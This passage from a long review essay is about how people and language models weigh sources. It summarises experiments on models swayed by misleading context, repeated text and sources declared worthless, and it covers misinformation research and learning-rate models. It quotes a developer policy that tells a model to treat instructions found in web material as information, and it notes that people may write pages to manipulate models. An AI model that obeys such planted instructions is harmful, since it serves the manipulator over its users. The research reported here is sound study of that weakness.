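They conclude that the checklist produced blanket scepticism, since the models that came to trust impossible statistics much less also trusted valid ones less. This seems too harsh, because the gap between trust in valid statistics and trust in impossible ones widened in all six models. In GPT-5.4, it grew from 0.10 to 0.28 with almost no loss of trust in valid statistics. However, a checklist of this kind only helps someone who already knows what errors to expect.

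Measurements of internal activity in two of the models point to the same weakness. When a model read only the analyst's message, its activity showed whether the statistics were valid. When it read the whole chat, its activity predicted validity no better than chance, but still showed whether the method sounded appropriate. Pradhan and Goley suggest that this comes from training on published text, where careful methodological language is a good sign of quality and the statistics are nearly always consistent, so a model gains little from learning to check them.

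### Knowing the better record and using it

A track record is more direct evidence of reliability than a job title or a confidence interval. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models 500 short scenarios in which sources disagreed. In one test, a source that had been right in seven of its last eight reports contradicted a source that had been right in only four of eight. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, separately, which side it supported. They then swapped the two records and left everything else the same.

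Under the Beta rule described earlier, the two sources' records justify trust of 0.80 and 0.50, so the better source's claim is four times as likely to be true as the other's. A model that has to choose should therefore always choose the better source's claim, and swapping the records should change its choice every time, an effect of 100 percentage points. The table shows the measured effect for seven of the models. The last two columns show how much their choices changed when the reports came from separate observations instead of a shared one, and when the reports appeared in a different order.

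| Model | Identified the better record | Swapping records | Separate observations | Order on the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | −8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | −43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | −13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 5.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

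All seven models correctly identified which source had the better record, but some did not use that record when choosing a side. GPT-6 Sol always sided with the source that had the better record. It seemed not to use whether observations were separate, but in another test its choices changed by 42 points when two messengers passed on separate observations instead of the same one. How much a model uses a cue therefore depends on the other information it is given.

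Repetition had less effect here than in the experiment by Schuster and colleagues. Repeating one report moved Qwen3.5-27B by 2 points, and having a second person pass on the same observation moved it by about 6, while a separate observation moved it by 59. This may be because these scenarios described where each report came from, whereas Schuster and colleagues gave only a source's name.

Zhang and colleagues could also make models use the information they had about sources. Restating the facts about each source just before the question raised the effect of swapping records in Qwen3.5-27B from 1 point to 26. Organising those facts by source and adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64. The effect barely changed in a smaller model from the same family.

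Models weigh real signs of reliability, including a source's track record and independence, but which signs they use varies greatly from model to model. They also respond to features that only resemble evidence, such as statistical language and repeated text. A model's ability to explain which source is better does not reliably predict which one it will follow.

### Sources declared worthless

A source can sway small models even when they have been told it is always wrong. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) gave three models with two to three billion parameters multiple-choice questions and added that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a certain answer was right. The professor influenced the models most, and the friend and the dog influenced them about equally.

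On average, a hint multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by roughly the same factor whether the model had thought it likely or unlikely. Bayes' rule prescribes this for a source of fixed reliability, so the form of the change was sensible. The size was not. If a source is right with probability *r* and otherwise picks one of three wrong answers at random, the likelihood ratio for its suggestion is

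3*r* / (1 − *r*)

A hint from a source that is right 25% of the time should have no effect, and a hint from a source that is never right should rule the answer out. Guo and colleagues told two of the models that a source had one of these accuracies, and both still became substantially more likely to choose its answer. The models responded correctly when a hint said that an answer was wrong, so they could use negative information when it was explicit.

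Guo and colleagues suspect that training is part of the cause, because it may reward models for going along with users. In a small simulation, they rewarded a model equally for following an informative source and a useless one, and it came to rely on both, though more on the informative one.

### What developers ask of models

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude asks it to use judgement instead of a fixed ranking of sources. Claude may reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that the tool is faulty, but should be sceptical of low-quality websites. Under this policy, Claude believes established tools by default but needs reasons to believe low-quality websites. It should treat any instructions in such material as information, not as commands, whether or not it believes the material.

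Models already know most of what they need to follow a stated policy of this kind, but it is hard to get them to act on it. Ahdritz and Kleiman, citing OpenAI, report that tools which search the web and write reports often confuse reliable information with jokes or rumours. It is also unclear how developers should want models to rank sources. Schuster and colleagues think that trust in institutions is generally good, but warn against using one ranking in every context, because interest groups can capture institutions and individuals from marginalised groups are sometimes more credible than the official view. Developers must also expect some people to write web pages to influence models.

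### Models compared with people

Models and people share some weaknesses. Schuster and colleagues compare the effect of repeated text on models to the illusory truth effect in people. Models and people also both give some weight to sources they know to be worthless. Vidal-Perez and colleagues' participants did this with the agent that lied half the time.

People handled sources that were usually wrong better than language models did. The participants in Schulz and colleagues' first experiment learned to reverse such a source's advice, while the small models in Guo and colleagues' experiment moved towards the answers of a source that was never right. The tests were not equivalent, since the people saw the correct answer after each round and the models were only told how accurate the source was. Pradhan and Goley also note that people stop being impressed by precise figures when they recognise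 that such precision is impossible, which the models often failed to do.

Language models may differ most from people in how firmly they hold their own opinions. People who take advice usually stay closer to their own estimate than to the adviser's. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, took 995 questions that a model with 30 billion parameters had answered correctly 30 times out of 30, and added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer. The model's accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. The drop was smaller in their main tests, which used a single piece of misleading context, and smallest for facts where the model also answered related questions correctly. With one misleading peer, the same model's accuracy fell by about 18 points on those facts and 29 points on facts it knew only in isolation.

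## How common bad sources are, and what each mistake costs

Anyone who acts on reports can go wrong by accepting a false one or rejecting a true one. Guarding against one mistake usually makes the other more common, so the best policy depends on how many reports are false and how much harm each mistake does. For example, a language model that ignored its context would keep its right answers when the context was misleading, but it would also ignore true corrections.

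### A filter that is right 80% of the time

Suppose a hearer has a filter, some way of judging reports that passes 80% of true ones and blocks 80% of false ones. Let *f* be the share of reports that are false, and suppose that accepting a falsehood costs *k* times as much as rejecting a truth. Counting the cost of one rejected truth as 1, the average cost per report is

believing everything: *k* × *f*

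using the filter: 0.2 × (1 − *f*) + 0.2 × *k* × *f*

The filter is therefore better when

*k* × *f* / (1 − *f*) > 0.2 / 0.8

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, this happens when more than 20% of reports are false. If accepting a falsehood is four times as harmful as the other mistake, the threshold falls to about 6%. The table shows the total harm from 100 reports under each policy.

| False reports | Believe all, equal costs | Filter, equal costs | Reject all, equal costs | Believe all, falsehoods cost 4 | Filter, falsehoods cost 4 | Reject all, falsehoods cost 4 |
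|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 20 | 95 | 20 | 23 | 95 |
| 10% | 10 | 20 | 90 | 40 | 26 | 90 |
| 20% | 20 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 32 | 80 |
| 50% | 50 | 20 | 50 | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| 90% | 90 | 20 | 10 | 360 | 74 | 10 |

When 20% of reports are false, the filter blocks 16 true reports and 16 false ones out of every hundred, so a blocked report is as likely to be true as false. Below 20%, most blocked reports are true. When falsehoods are very common, the hearer does better by rejecting every report.

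How bad each mistake is should affect what the hearer does, but not what he believes. He should act on a report when its probability of being true is above *k* / (1 + *k*), where *k* is how many times worse it is to accept a falsehood than to reject a truth. This threshold is 0.50 if the two mistakes are equally bad and 0.80 if accepting a falsehood is four times as bad. Ignoring a true warning of a gas leak is worse than acting on a false one. If it is four times as bad, the filter does better than believing everything only when more than half of such warnings are false.

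The less accurate a filter is, the more common lies must be for it to be useful. People who judge strangers by their manner accept 61% of true statements and reject 47% of lies. If believing a lie is as bad as rejecting a true statement, judging by manner is better than believing everyone only when more than 45% of statements are lies.

### Discrimination and readiness to believe

A hearer can reject more falsehoods by getting better at telling them from truths, or by believing less of everything. *Signal detection theory* distinguishes between these two changes. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, explain how the theory applies to news.

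Reports vary in how true they seem to the hearer. True reports seem truer on average, but some false reports seem truer than some true ones. The hearer accepts every report that seems truer than some cut-off, called the *criterion*. His *discrimination* is the distance between the averages for true and false reports, measured in standard deviations. If he moves the criterion, he accepts more or fewer reports of both kinds, but his discrimination stays the same.

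If both kinds of report follow bell curves of equal width, the 80% filter has a discrimination of 1.68 and its criterion is halfway between the averages. The table shows what happens when a hearer with this discrimination moves his criterion in an environment where 5% of reports are false.

| Criterion | True reports accepted | False reports blocked | Cost of 100 reports, equal costs | Cost of 100 reports, falsehoods cost 4 |
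|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (believe everything) | 100% | 0% | 5 | 20 |
| Very lenient | 99.5% | 18% | 4.5 | 17 |
| Lenient | 96% | 47% | 6.3 | 14 |
| Halfway | 80% | 80% | 20 | 23 |
| Strict | 70% | 88% | 29 | 31 |

The very lenient criterion is best when the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, and the lenient one is best when accepting a falsehood is four times as bad as rejecting a truth. So the thresholds of 20% and 6% apply only to a filter whose strictness is fixed. A hearer who can adjust his criterion never has to do worse than believing everything, although when the mistakes are equally bad he avoids only half a mistake per hundred reports. In this environment, believing everything except the most obvious falsehoods is close to the best policy.

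### Fight misinformation, or raise trust in reliable news?

Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, applied this reasoning to the news. They simulated 1,000 people, most of whom saw little news and a few of whom saw a lot. On average, 5% of the news was misinformation, and people accepted 60% of reliable news and 30% of misinformation. They scored the whole environment by the percentage of all news that was reliable and accepted, minus the percentage that was misinformation and accepted, so rejecting reliable news lowered the score as much as accepting misinformation.

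The starting score is 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 30, or 55.5. If people stopped accepting misinformation, the score would rise by 1.5 points. Each extra percentage point of reliable news they accepted would raise it by 0.95. Acerbi and colleagues conclude that a one-point gain in acceptance of reliable news is worth as much as eliminating belief in misinformation. By their formula it takes about 1.6 points, but this hardly weakens their argument. Even if people began by accepting 90% of misinformation, a gain of about five points would match the benefit of eliminating that belief.

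They also tried versions in which accepting misinformation made people reject more reliable news, or made misinformation more common. Their conclusion held even when accepting misinformation reduced trust in reliable news a hundred times as much as accepting reliable news reduced belief in misinformation. Misinformation took over from reliable news only when accepting misinformation increased its supply about a hundred times as much as accepting reliable news increased the supply of reliable news, a difference they consider highly unrealistic.

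**The figure of 5% depends on what counts as misinformation.** Acerbi and colleagues took it from studies of news consumption in the United States and Europe. It leaves out individuals' own posts, group chats and memes, and they note that the share may be higher in poorer countries. The Pulitzer Center reports that clearly fabricated news makes up just 0.15% of Americans' daily media diet, but quotes the researcher Jon Roozenbeek as saying that people who define misinformation this narrowly won't see much of it. Undark's *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* (2024), a podcast episode with Mercier and the psychologist Sander van der Linden, notes that researchers disagree about how widespread false information is and how much it affects people.

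The 5% is also the share of news that comes from bad sources, not the share that is false. Suppose that reliable outlets are wrong in 5% of their stories and bad ones in half of theirs. Then about 7% of all stories are false, and two-thirds of the false ones come from reliable outlets. Getting people to accept more reliable news would therefore spread some errors, but it would still do much more good than harm if believing a false story is as bad as rejecting a true one.

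**Some falsehoods may do far more harm than a typical truth does good.** *A focus shift in the evaluation of misinformation interventions* (Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2023) points to harmful effects on health and society. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) gives the example of Iran, where poisonings surged early in the Covid pandemic, linked to a false belief that drinking alcohol disinfectant could prevent or treat the disease. If accepting a falsehood did four times as much harm as rejecting a truth, ending belief in misinformation would be worth about six extra points of trust in reliable news instead of 1.6.

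Acerbi and colleagues reply that a true report can counter any false one, so accepting the true report does as much good as accepting the false one does harm. But this holds only for people who would otherwise have believed the falsehood. Someone who had never thought of drinking disinfectant gains little from reading that it is poisonous. Acerbi and colleagues also argue that most misinformation seems to have little effect on what people do, which is a better reason for weighting the mistakes about equally in general, though not in every case.

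**Trust in reliable news may be hard to raise.** Nieman Lab (2022) objected that debunking a false story is probably easier than increasing trust broadly. The simulation compares the benefits of two changes but doesn't account for the effort each would take. Acerbi and colleagues call raising trust "a daunting task" and report that labels rating the credibility of news sources have often had no effect. They also say that misinformation is rare partly because people fight it, so they don't recommend ending those efforts.

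The acceptance rates are also uncertain. They come from experiments described in the paper's appendix, *Estimation of the acceptance rate of fake news and reliable information*, and researchers picked the headlines by hand in most of them. In one experiment, an algorithm chose popular recent stories instead, and participants accepted 57% of the true news and 37% of the fake news.

If people judged all their news this way, they would be far too sceptical. Of every 100 stories, they would reject 38 reliable ones and accept 1.5 pieces of misinformation. Being this strict would make sense only if accepting misinformation were about 21 times as bad as rejecting reliable news. But where half of all headlines are false, the same acceptance rates are close to the best these readers could achieve if both mistakes were equally bad. Participants who expect many fakes in an experiment may therefore be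 stricter there than at home.

Other evidence also suggests that people in experiments judge news fairly well but lean towards doubt. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* combined results from 194,438 participants in 40 countries. They rated true news as much more accurate than false news (by 1.12 standard deviations), and were slightly better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. Fact-checkers had already examined the false stories, so people may do worse with subtler errors.

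### Warnings and training

Many attempts to protect people from misinformation involve warning them about it or teaching them its techniques. These can do more harm than good if they only make people stricter. Suppose a warning moves a hearer from the halfway criterion in the table to the strict one. If 5% of reports are false, he rejects about 0.4 more false reports in every hundred, but also 9.5 more true ones. The change is worthwhile only if accepting a falsehood does at least 25 times as much harm as rejecting a truth.

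Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite a 2020 study by Clayton and colleagues in which a general warning about misleading information on social media reduced belief in true headlines as well as false ones.

The main dispute concerns *inoculation*, which exposes people to a weakened form of misinformation so that they can resist it later. In the online game *Bad News*, players try to win followers by spreading misinformation through techniques such as impersonation and conspiracy theories. Early studies found that people rated false headlines as less reliable after playing. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. When the true and false headlines were comparable, the games made players more likely to call any headline false, but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. A separate experiment, *Mixed News about the Bad News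 Game*, found the same shift and little if any improvement in telling them apart.

Earlier studies could miss this even if they compared ratings of true and false news. When a hearer moves from the lenient criterion in the table to the halfway one, he accepts 80% of true reports instead of 96%, and 20% of false ones instead of 53%. The gap between the two rates grows from 43 to 60 points, although he is no better at telling true reports from false ones. Higham and his co-authors therefore recommend a measure that covers every possible criterion. It is the chance that a random true item gets a higher rating than a random false one, which is 0.50 for someone guessing and about 0.88 for this hearer.

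Supporters of inoculation have replied using the same theory. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, by Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more sceptical in general. The psychologist Tom Stafford writes in *Helping people spot misinformation* that this moved him back towards thinking that inoculation works. His remaining doubt is that the experiments come from one extended research group, so they may all share a flaw, such as using false headlines that are unrealistically easy to recognise.

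Another analysis reached the opposite conclusion. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* combined 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and found that inoculation and media literacy training made people stricter but no more discerning. Paying people made them more discerning without making them stricter, so some of their mistakes may come from lack of effort instead of lack of skill.

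Seabrooke and colleagues retested one of the most favourable results for the game *Bad News*, which came from a study of 1,002 people in India. That study used one set of headlines before the game and another after it, so the improvement might have come from an easier second set. The researchers gave half of their 150 Indian participants the sets in the opposite order, and found no clear change in either discrimination or strictness. Their experiment was large enough to detect a moderate improvement but could easily have missed a small one. Inoculation may therefore help a little, but the evidence doesn't yet show that it reliably does more than make people doubtful.

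### Children who have met falsehoods check more

The hearer can often check a report before accepting or rejecting it. Checking makes sense when its burden is smaller than the harm he expects from deciding without it. If he would otherwise believe the report, that harm is *k* × *f*, so he should be willing to accept four times the burden where falsehoods are four times as common.

In *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*, Orticio, Meyer and Kidd (2024) tested whether children behave this way. They showed 60 children aged four to six an e-book about animals. Half of the children saw 12 true statements, and the other half saw eight true statements and four plainly false ones, such as that zebras have red and green stripes.

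The children then read that all "zorpies", an invented alien species, have exactly three eyes under their glasses. The screen showed 20 zorpies, and the children could remove the glasses from as many as they liked before deciding whether the claim was true. Children who had seen only true statements checked 2.2 zorpies on average, those who had seen some false ones checked 6.6, and some children checked all 20.

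In a second experiment with 62 children aged four to seven, the statements appeared as separate search results, each read in a different voice. The share of false statements ranged from 0% to 80%. The more false statements the children had heard, the more zorpies they checked, and this pattern was clearest among the older children. They were apparently judging the whole collection of sources, since the voice that made the claim about zorpies was new to them.

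The claim was true, so the extra checking didn't make these children more accurate. Orticio and colleagues used simulations to show that extra checking would have helped if the claim had been false. For example, if two of the 20 zorpies had lacked three eyes, a child who checked two zorpies would have had a 19% chance of finding at least one exception, and a child who checked seven would have had a 59% chance.

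The children adapted to their environment, at least in the right direction, by checking more where a new claim was more likely to be false. This also avoided the main drawback of a stricter criterion, which is rejecting true claims, because nearly all the children accepted the true claim in the end. Orticio and colleagues contrast this with research on adults, who wrongly rejected many true headlines after seeing a mostly false news feed.

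The experiments don't show that the children checked the right amount. Checking took only a tap on the screen and always gave a clear answer, whereas a reader who doubts a news story may not know where to look. The children also adapted to the number of falsehoods they noticed, not the actual number. A child surrounded by falsehoods too subtle to notice would have no reason to become more careful, and might end up as trusting as one who had heard only truths.

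Orticio and colleagues suggest that protecting children from all false information could weaken their scepticism. This is plausible, but they tested children immediately after a few minutes of exposure, so the experiments don't show how growing up with carefully selected information would affect them.

### Knowing the source, or having more reports

A hearer who can't check a report may still find out who made it. But star ratings and language model summaries often combine many reports without showing their sources. In *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources*, Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues (2026) ask how many extra reports would make up for not knowing each one's source.

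In this model, a claim is either true or false, and each report comes from a new source picked at random from a known mixture. A *source-aware* hearer learns how reliable each source is, while a *source-blind* hearer sees only the reports. The blind hearer should treat every report as if it came from the average source, as the hearer in the first section did with strangers. If the sources vary more in reliability around the same average, the blind hearer does no better or worse, but the aware hearer benefits because he can rely on the good sources and ignore the useless ones.

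Let *ε* (epsilon) be the average source's hit rate minus its false-positive rate. If no source is anti-reliable, the advantage of knowing the sources is at most

2 × ln(1 − *ε*) / ln(1 − *ε*²)

which is close to 2/*ε* when *ε* is small. With a large number of reports, a blind hearer choosing between two options can make mistakes as rarely as an aware one if he has this many times as many reports. If the average source is right 75% of the time, *ε* is 0.50 and the limit is 4.8. If the average source is right only 51% of the time, *ε* is 0.02 and the limit is 101. The paper also quotes limits of 8 and 200 for these two cases, but its formula gives the lower figures.

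The limit comes from the worst case for the blind hearer, in which a few sources are perfect and the rest are randomisers. If 2% are perfect, the average source is right 51% of the time. With 100 reports, an aware hearer has an 87% chance of hearing from at least one perfect source and so learning the answer. Otherwise he guesses, which makes him wrong about 7% of the time overall. A blind hearer who follows the majority needs about 5,700 reports to match that error rate.

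Knowing the sources helps much less in less extreme mixtures. When 70% of sources are right 90% of the time and the rest are randomisers, the blind hearer needs only about 1.75 times as many reports in the long run as one who knows the sources. A website that can easily collect twice as many reviews may therefore lose little by hiding who wrote them.

Immorlica and colleagues' theorem shows that, with enough extra reports, the aware hearer no longer does better in every decision. They make a stronger claim, that the blind hearer then does at least as well in every decision. The difference matters when one mistake is extremely harmful. A report from a source known to be perfect can make the aware hearer certain, but no number of anonymous reports can make the blind hearer certain if the average source is sometimes wrong. Someone deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat may reasonably prefer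 a small chance of hearing from a known expert to thousands of anonymous opinions.

**There is no such limit if some sources are liars.** If half of the sources always tell the truth and half always lie, an aware hearer learns the answer from one report, while a blind hearer never learns anything. In the milder mixture from the first section, where 70% of sources are right 90% of the time and the rest are wrong 90% of the time, the blind hearer needs about 9.5 times as many reports as the aware hearer, and the extra reports help only if their errors are independent.

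## Whether the truth comes out, and whether reliability lasts

Most of the calculations so far assume that a source's reliability stays constant. But a newspaper may get a new owner, and a thermometer may drift. An agent who judges a source by its track record can notice such a change only if he learns whether its reports were true. We therefore have to consider how fast sources change together with how often the truth comes out.

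### The learning rate

The simplest rule that copes with change is

new trust = old trust + rate × surprise

The surprise is the outcome (1 for a correct report, 0 for a wrong one) minus the old trust. The *learning rate*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a single outcome counts. If a source trusted at 0.90 makes a mistake, an agent with a rate of 0.10 lowers his trust to 0.81, and an agent with a rate of 0.50 lowers it to 0.45.

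Counting hits and misses with the Beta rule is equivalent to updating trust at a rate that keeps falling. After 100 outcomes, the rate for the next one is about 0.01. A falling rate suits a source whose reliability never changes, but it makes a long record very hard to overturn. Suppose a source is right 90 times in 100 and its reliability then drops to 50%. It takes about 300 more reports for the agent's trust to fall to 0.60 on average, compared with 14 at a constant rate of 0.10.

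A constant rate has its own drawback, because the agent never stops reacting to chance. The table shows the trade-off for a source that alternates between 90% and 50% reliability. The third column shows how far trust typically strays from 0.90 (its standard deviation) while the source stays 90% reliable. The last three columns show the penalty for misplaced trust, measured as the average squared gap between trust and reliability.

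| Rate | Reports until trust falls to 0.60 | Typical chance error | Penalty, switch every 1,000 reports | Penalty, switch every 100 | Penalty, switch every 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 69 | 0.03 | 0.006 | 0.033 | 0.042 |
| 0.05 | 28 | 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.021 | 0.043 |
| 0.10 | 14 | 0.07 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.042 |
| 0.20 | 7 | 0.10 | 0.019 | 0.023 | 0.041 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.057 | 0.059 | 0.067 |

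The best learning rate is higher when the source changes faster. But when the source switches every 20 reports, no constant rate beats fixing trust at 0.70, which always gives a penalty of 0.040, because by the time a learner has worked out how good the source is, it is about to change again.

Bayes' rule shows why the same evidence should count for more in a volatile environment. Suppose a source known to be 90% reliable makes three mistakes in a row. If such sources drop to 50% about once in 100 reports, the chance that this one has dropped is 61%. If they drop about once in 1,000 reports, the chance is only 13%, and the mistakes are probably bad luck.

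### When outcomes are rare or late

An agent who learns the truth about only one report in five has a fifth as many chances to notice a change. If the source switches every 100 reports, he sees about 20 outcomes between switches, which puts him in the last column of the table. The simple rule can then do no better than fixed trust, although it would have worked well with full feedback.

Delay does similar damage, because the agent goes on trusting the source as it used to be until the first outcomes after a switch arrive. With a switch every 100 reports and a rate of 0.10, he does worse than he would with fixed trust once outcomes arrive more than about 14 reports late. For example, if a patient learns years later whether a doctor's advice was right, the doctor may no longer practise the same way.

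If outcomes never arrive, the agent has to judge reports by their plausibility or leave his trust where it is.

### Fixed share: following the best source when it changes

Hedge, which shifts weight away from sources as they make mistakes, adapts poorly when reliability changes, for the same reason as the Beta rule. Suppose one of ten sources is right 90% of the time for 500 questions and 50% of the time after that, while a second is right 50% of the time at first and 90% afterwards. By question 500, the first source has made about 200 fewer errors. The second needs another 500 questions to catch up, and until then Hedge favours the source that is now less reliable.

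Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, solved this with a small addition. After each question, the agent updates the weights as in Hedge and scales them to add up to 1. He then takes a small share *s* of the total weight and divides it equally among all *N* sources:

new weight = (1 − *s*) × Hedge weight + *s* / *N*

No weight can now fall below *s*/*N*, so a source that starts to do well can recover (Abernethy, 2013, *Fixed Share Forecaster*). In the example, a share of 0.001 keeps the second source's weight at 0.0001 or more. With the same *η* as before (0.136), the second source catches up by the time it has made 68 fewer errors than the first, which takes about 170 questions instead of 500.

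The guarantee is also more demanding than Hedge's. It compares the agent with someone who always follows the best source of the moment and switches *k* times in *T* questions. Robinson and Herbster, in *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory*, give a limit that applies to several measures of error. For squared error, if the agent combines the sources' forecasts in a suitable way, his total exceeds that person's by at most

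½ × [(*k* + 1) × ln *N* + *k* × ln((*T* − 1)/*k*) + *k*]

The first term comes from having to find the best source again in each stretch, and the rest comes from not knowing when the switches will happen. With 10 sources, 1,000 questions and four switches, the limit is about 19, or 0.019 per question.

The agent has to assume that switches are fairly rare. Abernethy shows this by imagining an adviser for every possible sequence of sources, including sequences that switch after every question. If the agent starts by giving all these advisers equal weight, his weights on the actual sources stay equal forever. He learns nothing from the sources' track records, because he has assumed that any source may be the best one next time, regardless of the past.

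The best share is *k*/(*T* − 1), so the agent also needs to know roughly how many switches to expect. Robinson and Herbster acknowledge that such quantities are usually unknown in practice. In Hu's *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (2026), a neural network adjusts the sharing as the agent goes along.

When the best source changes, the new one has often been the best before, as when one forecaster is better in summer and another in winter. Robinson and Herbster's method therefore gives more of the shared weight to sources that have done well in the past. With 500,000 sources, 4,000 questions and 40 switches among only five good sources, this lowers the limit from about 380 to about 270.

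### Whether people adjust their learning rate

*Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues, 2007) tested whether people learn faster when the world is changing. Eighteen volunteers repeatedly chose between a blue and a green rectangle, one of which was correct each time. In a stable phase of 120 rounds, blue was correct 75% of the time. In a volatile phase of 170 rounds, the better colour was correct 80% of the time, but which colour was better switched every 30 or 40 rounds. Half the volunteers had the volatile phase first.

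The researchers estimated each volunteer's learning rate from their choices and found higher rates in the volatile phase. They compared the volunteers with a Bayesian learner that estimates both the chance of blue and how fast that chance is changing. A run of unexpected outcomes raises its estimate of volatility, so it gives the next outcome more weight. The volunteers' average rates were close to this learner's in both phases.

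Behrens and colleagues conclude that people estimate and use volatility optimally, which is a strong claim given their evidence. The Bayesian learner predicted 87% of the volunteers' choices, but the simple rule with one constant learning rate per person predicted 85%. The researchers had also told the volunteers that the chances depended on recent outcomes, a hint people seldom get when judging a newspaper or a doctor.

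A follow-up in 2008 added an adviser who sometimes had reason to help and sometimes to mislead. The adviser's reliability and the colours' chances changed at different times, so participants had to track both. They seemed to learn about each in the same way. Neighbouring parts of the anterior cingulate cortex responded to the two kinds of volatility, but this brain activity doesn't show that people adjust their trust by the right amount.

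They may adjust it too little. *Dissecting how psychopathic traits are linked to learning in different contexts* (2025) fitted a similar model to 86 people who learned about both rewards and an adviser. The parameter for how strongly estimated volatility affects learning averaged 0.62 for rewards and 0.46 for the adviser, yet participants relied more on the adviser than on their own experience of the rewards. People who learn this way would be slow to notice an adviser getting worse.

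Learning about an adviser separately from the question at hand lets people carry their trust over to new questions. In *Integration of social cues and individual experiences during instrumental avoidance learning* (Pärnamets and Olsson, 2020), people tried to avoid electric shocks while seeing a partner's face. Some partners looked towards the more dangerous option and others looked at random. The model that best explained people's choices learned how safe each option was and how reliable each partner was, then combined the two. When people met the same partner again with new options, what they had learned about that partner could guide their choices before the first shock.

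### Rogers' paradox

An agent who can find things out for himself also has to decide when to learn from others. Copying takes little effort, but in a changing world the person he copies may be out of date. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers used a simple model to show that copying can spread through a population without making it better off.

In a version of his model, doing the right thing is worth 1. Individual learners always discover the right thing but lose 0.20 in doing so, so they end up with 0.80. Copiers avoid that loss by imitating a random member of the previous generation. Between generations, there is a 10% chance that the world changes and everyone's old behaviour becomes wrong.

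A lone copier is right 90% of the time, because everyone he might imitate was right a generation ago. He therefore gets 0.90, more than the 0.80 that individual learners get, so copying spreads. As it does, copiers increasingly imitate other copiers, whose information may be several generations old. When half the population copies, copiers get 0.82, and at 56% they get 0.80, the same as individual learners. Copying then stops spreading, and the population's average is 0.80, the same as if nobody copied.

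Average fitness is slightly higher, at about 0.82, when only 30% of people copy. But each individual learner would then gain by switching to copying, so the advantage disappears. Huang's scientists faced a similar conflict when choosing whom to listen to.

This result became known as Rogers' paradox because humans copy a great deal and have been very successful. Most replies drop the assumption that a person must be either a copier or an individual learner. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argued in 1995 that copying raises average fitness if it makes individual learning easier or more accurate. For example, people might investigate for themselves and copy only when their own evidence is unclear.

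In 2007 Magnus Enquist and colleagues proposed *critical social learning*, in which a person copies first, checks whether the behaviour works, and investigates only if it doesn't. If everyone in the example does this, everyone ends up doing the right thing, and only the 10% who copied something outdated lose 0.20 by investigating. The average payoff rises to 0.98, minus the loss from checking, so the policy is worthwhile if a check reduces the payoff by less than 0.18.

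This reply works only where people can find out whether what they copied is right. A farmer can see within a season whether a copied planting method works. Someone who copies a belief about life after death cannot check it, so Rogers' original conclusion still applies.

### The social learning tournament

In 2010 Luke Rendell, Kevin Laland and colleagues published the results of a computer tournament to find the best way to combine copying with individual learning. They offered a prize of €10,000 and received 104 entries. Each entry was a set of rules for simulated agents in a world with 100 possible behaviours, whose payoffs differed widely and changed over time.

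In each round, an agent could innovate, observe or exploit. An agent that innovated learned the payoff of a new behaviour by itself. One that observed saw what another agent had just done and roughly what it had earned. One that exploited used a behaviour it already knew and collected the payoff. An agent earned nothing in a round it spent learning, whether by innovating or observing. Agents died at random, and those that had earned more had more offspring.

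The entries first competed in pairs, and the best ten then competed together, with different rates of change and different amounts of copying error. The winner in both stages was *discountmachine*, by the Canadian graduate students Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap. When it learned, it almost always learned by observing, and it gave less weight to older information, as an agent with a constant learning rate does.

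Rendell and colleagues had expected successful entries to mix the two kinds of learning, but heavy copiers did remarkably well, even though innovating took no longer than observing. They attribute this to agents usually performing the best behaviour they knew, so that copiers saw behaviours someone had already selected. If payoffs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, a behaviour tried at random is worth 50 on average, while the best of five is worth 83. Copiers in Rogers' model don't get this benefit, because the people they imitate don't have several behaviours to choose from.

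Copying also protected agents against change. If a behaviour's payoff dropped, the agents using it soon switched, and copiers no longer saw it. This protection depends on agents learning their own payoffs at once, so the tournament is good evidence for copying where people quickly feel the results of what they do. It is weaker evidence about believing what people say, because an agent in the tournament could not recommend a behaviour it did not use itself.

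In an experiment with 1,492 people, Hertz, Bell and Raihani (2021, *Trusting and learning from others*) found that participants were more likely to follow advice than to copy a choice they had observed, although very paranoid participants followed advice less. In the longer run, some participants relied entirely on what they had learned from other people, while some went back to trial and error.

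### Software agents with unreliable advisers

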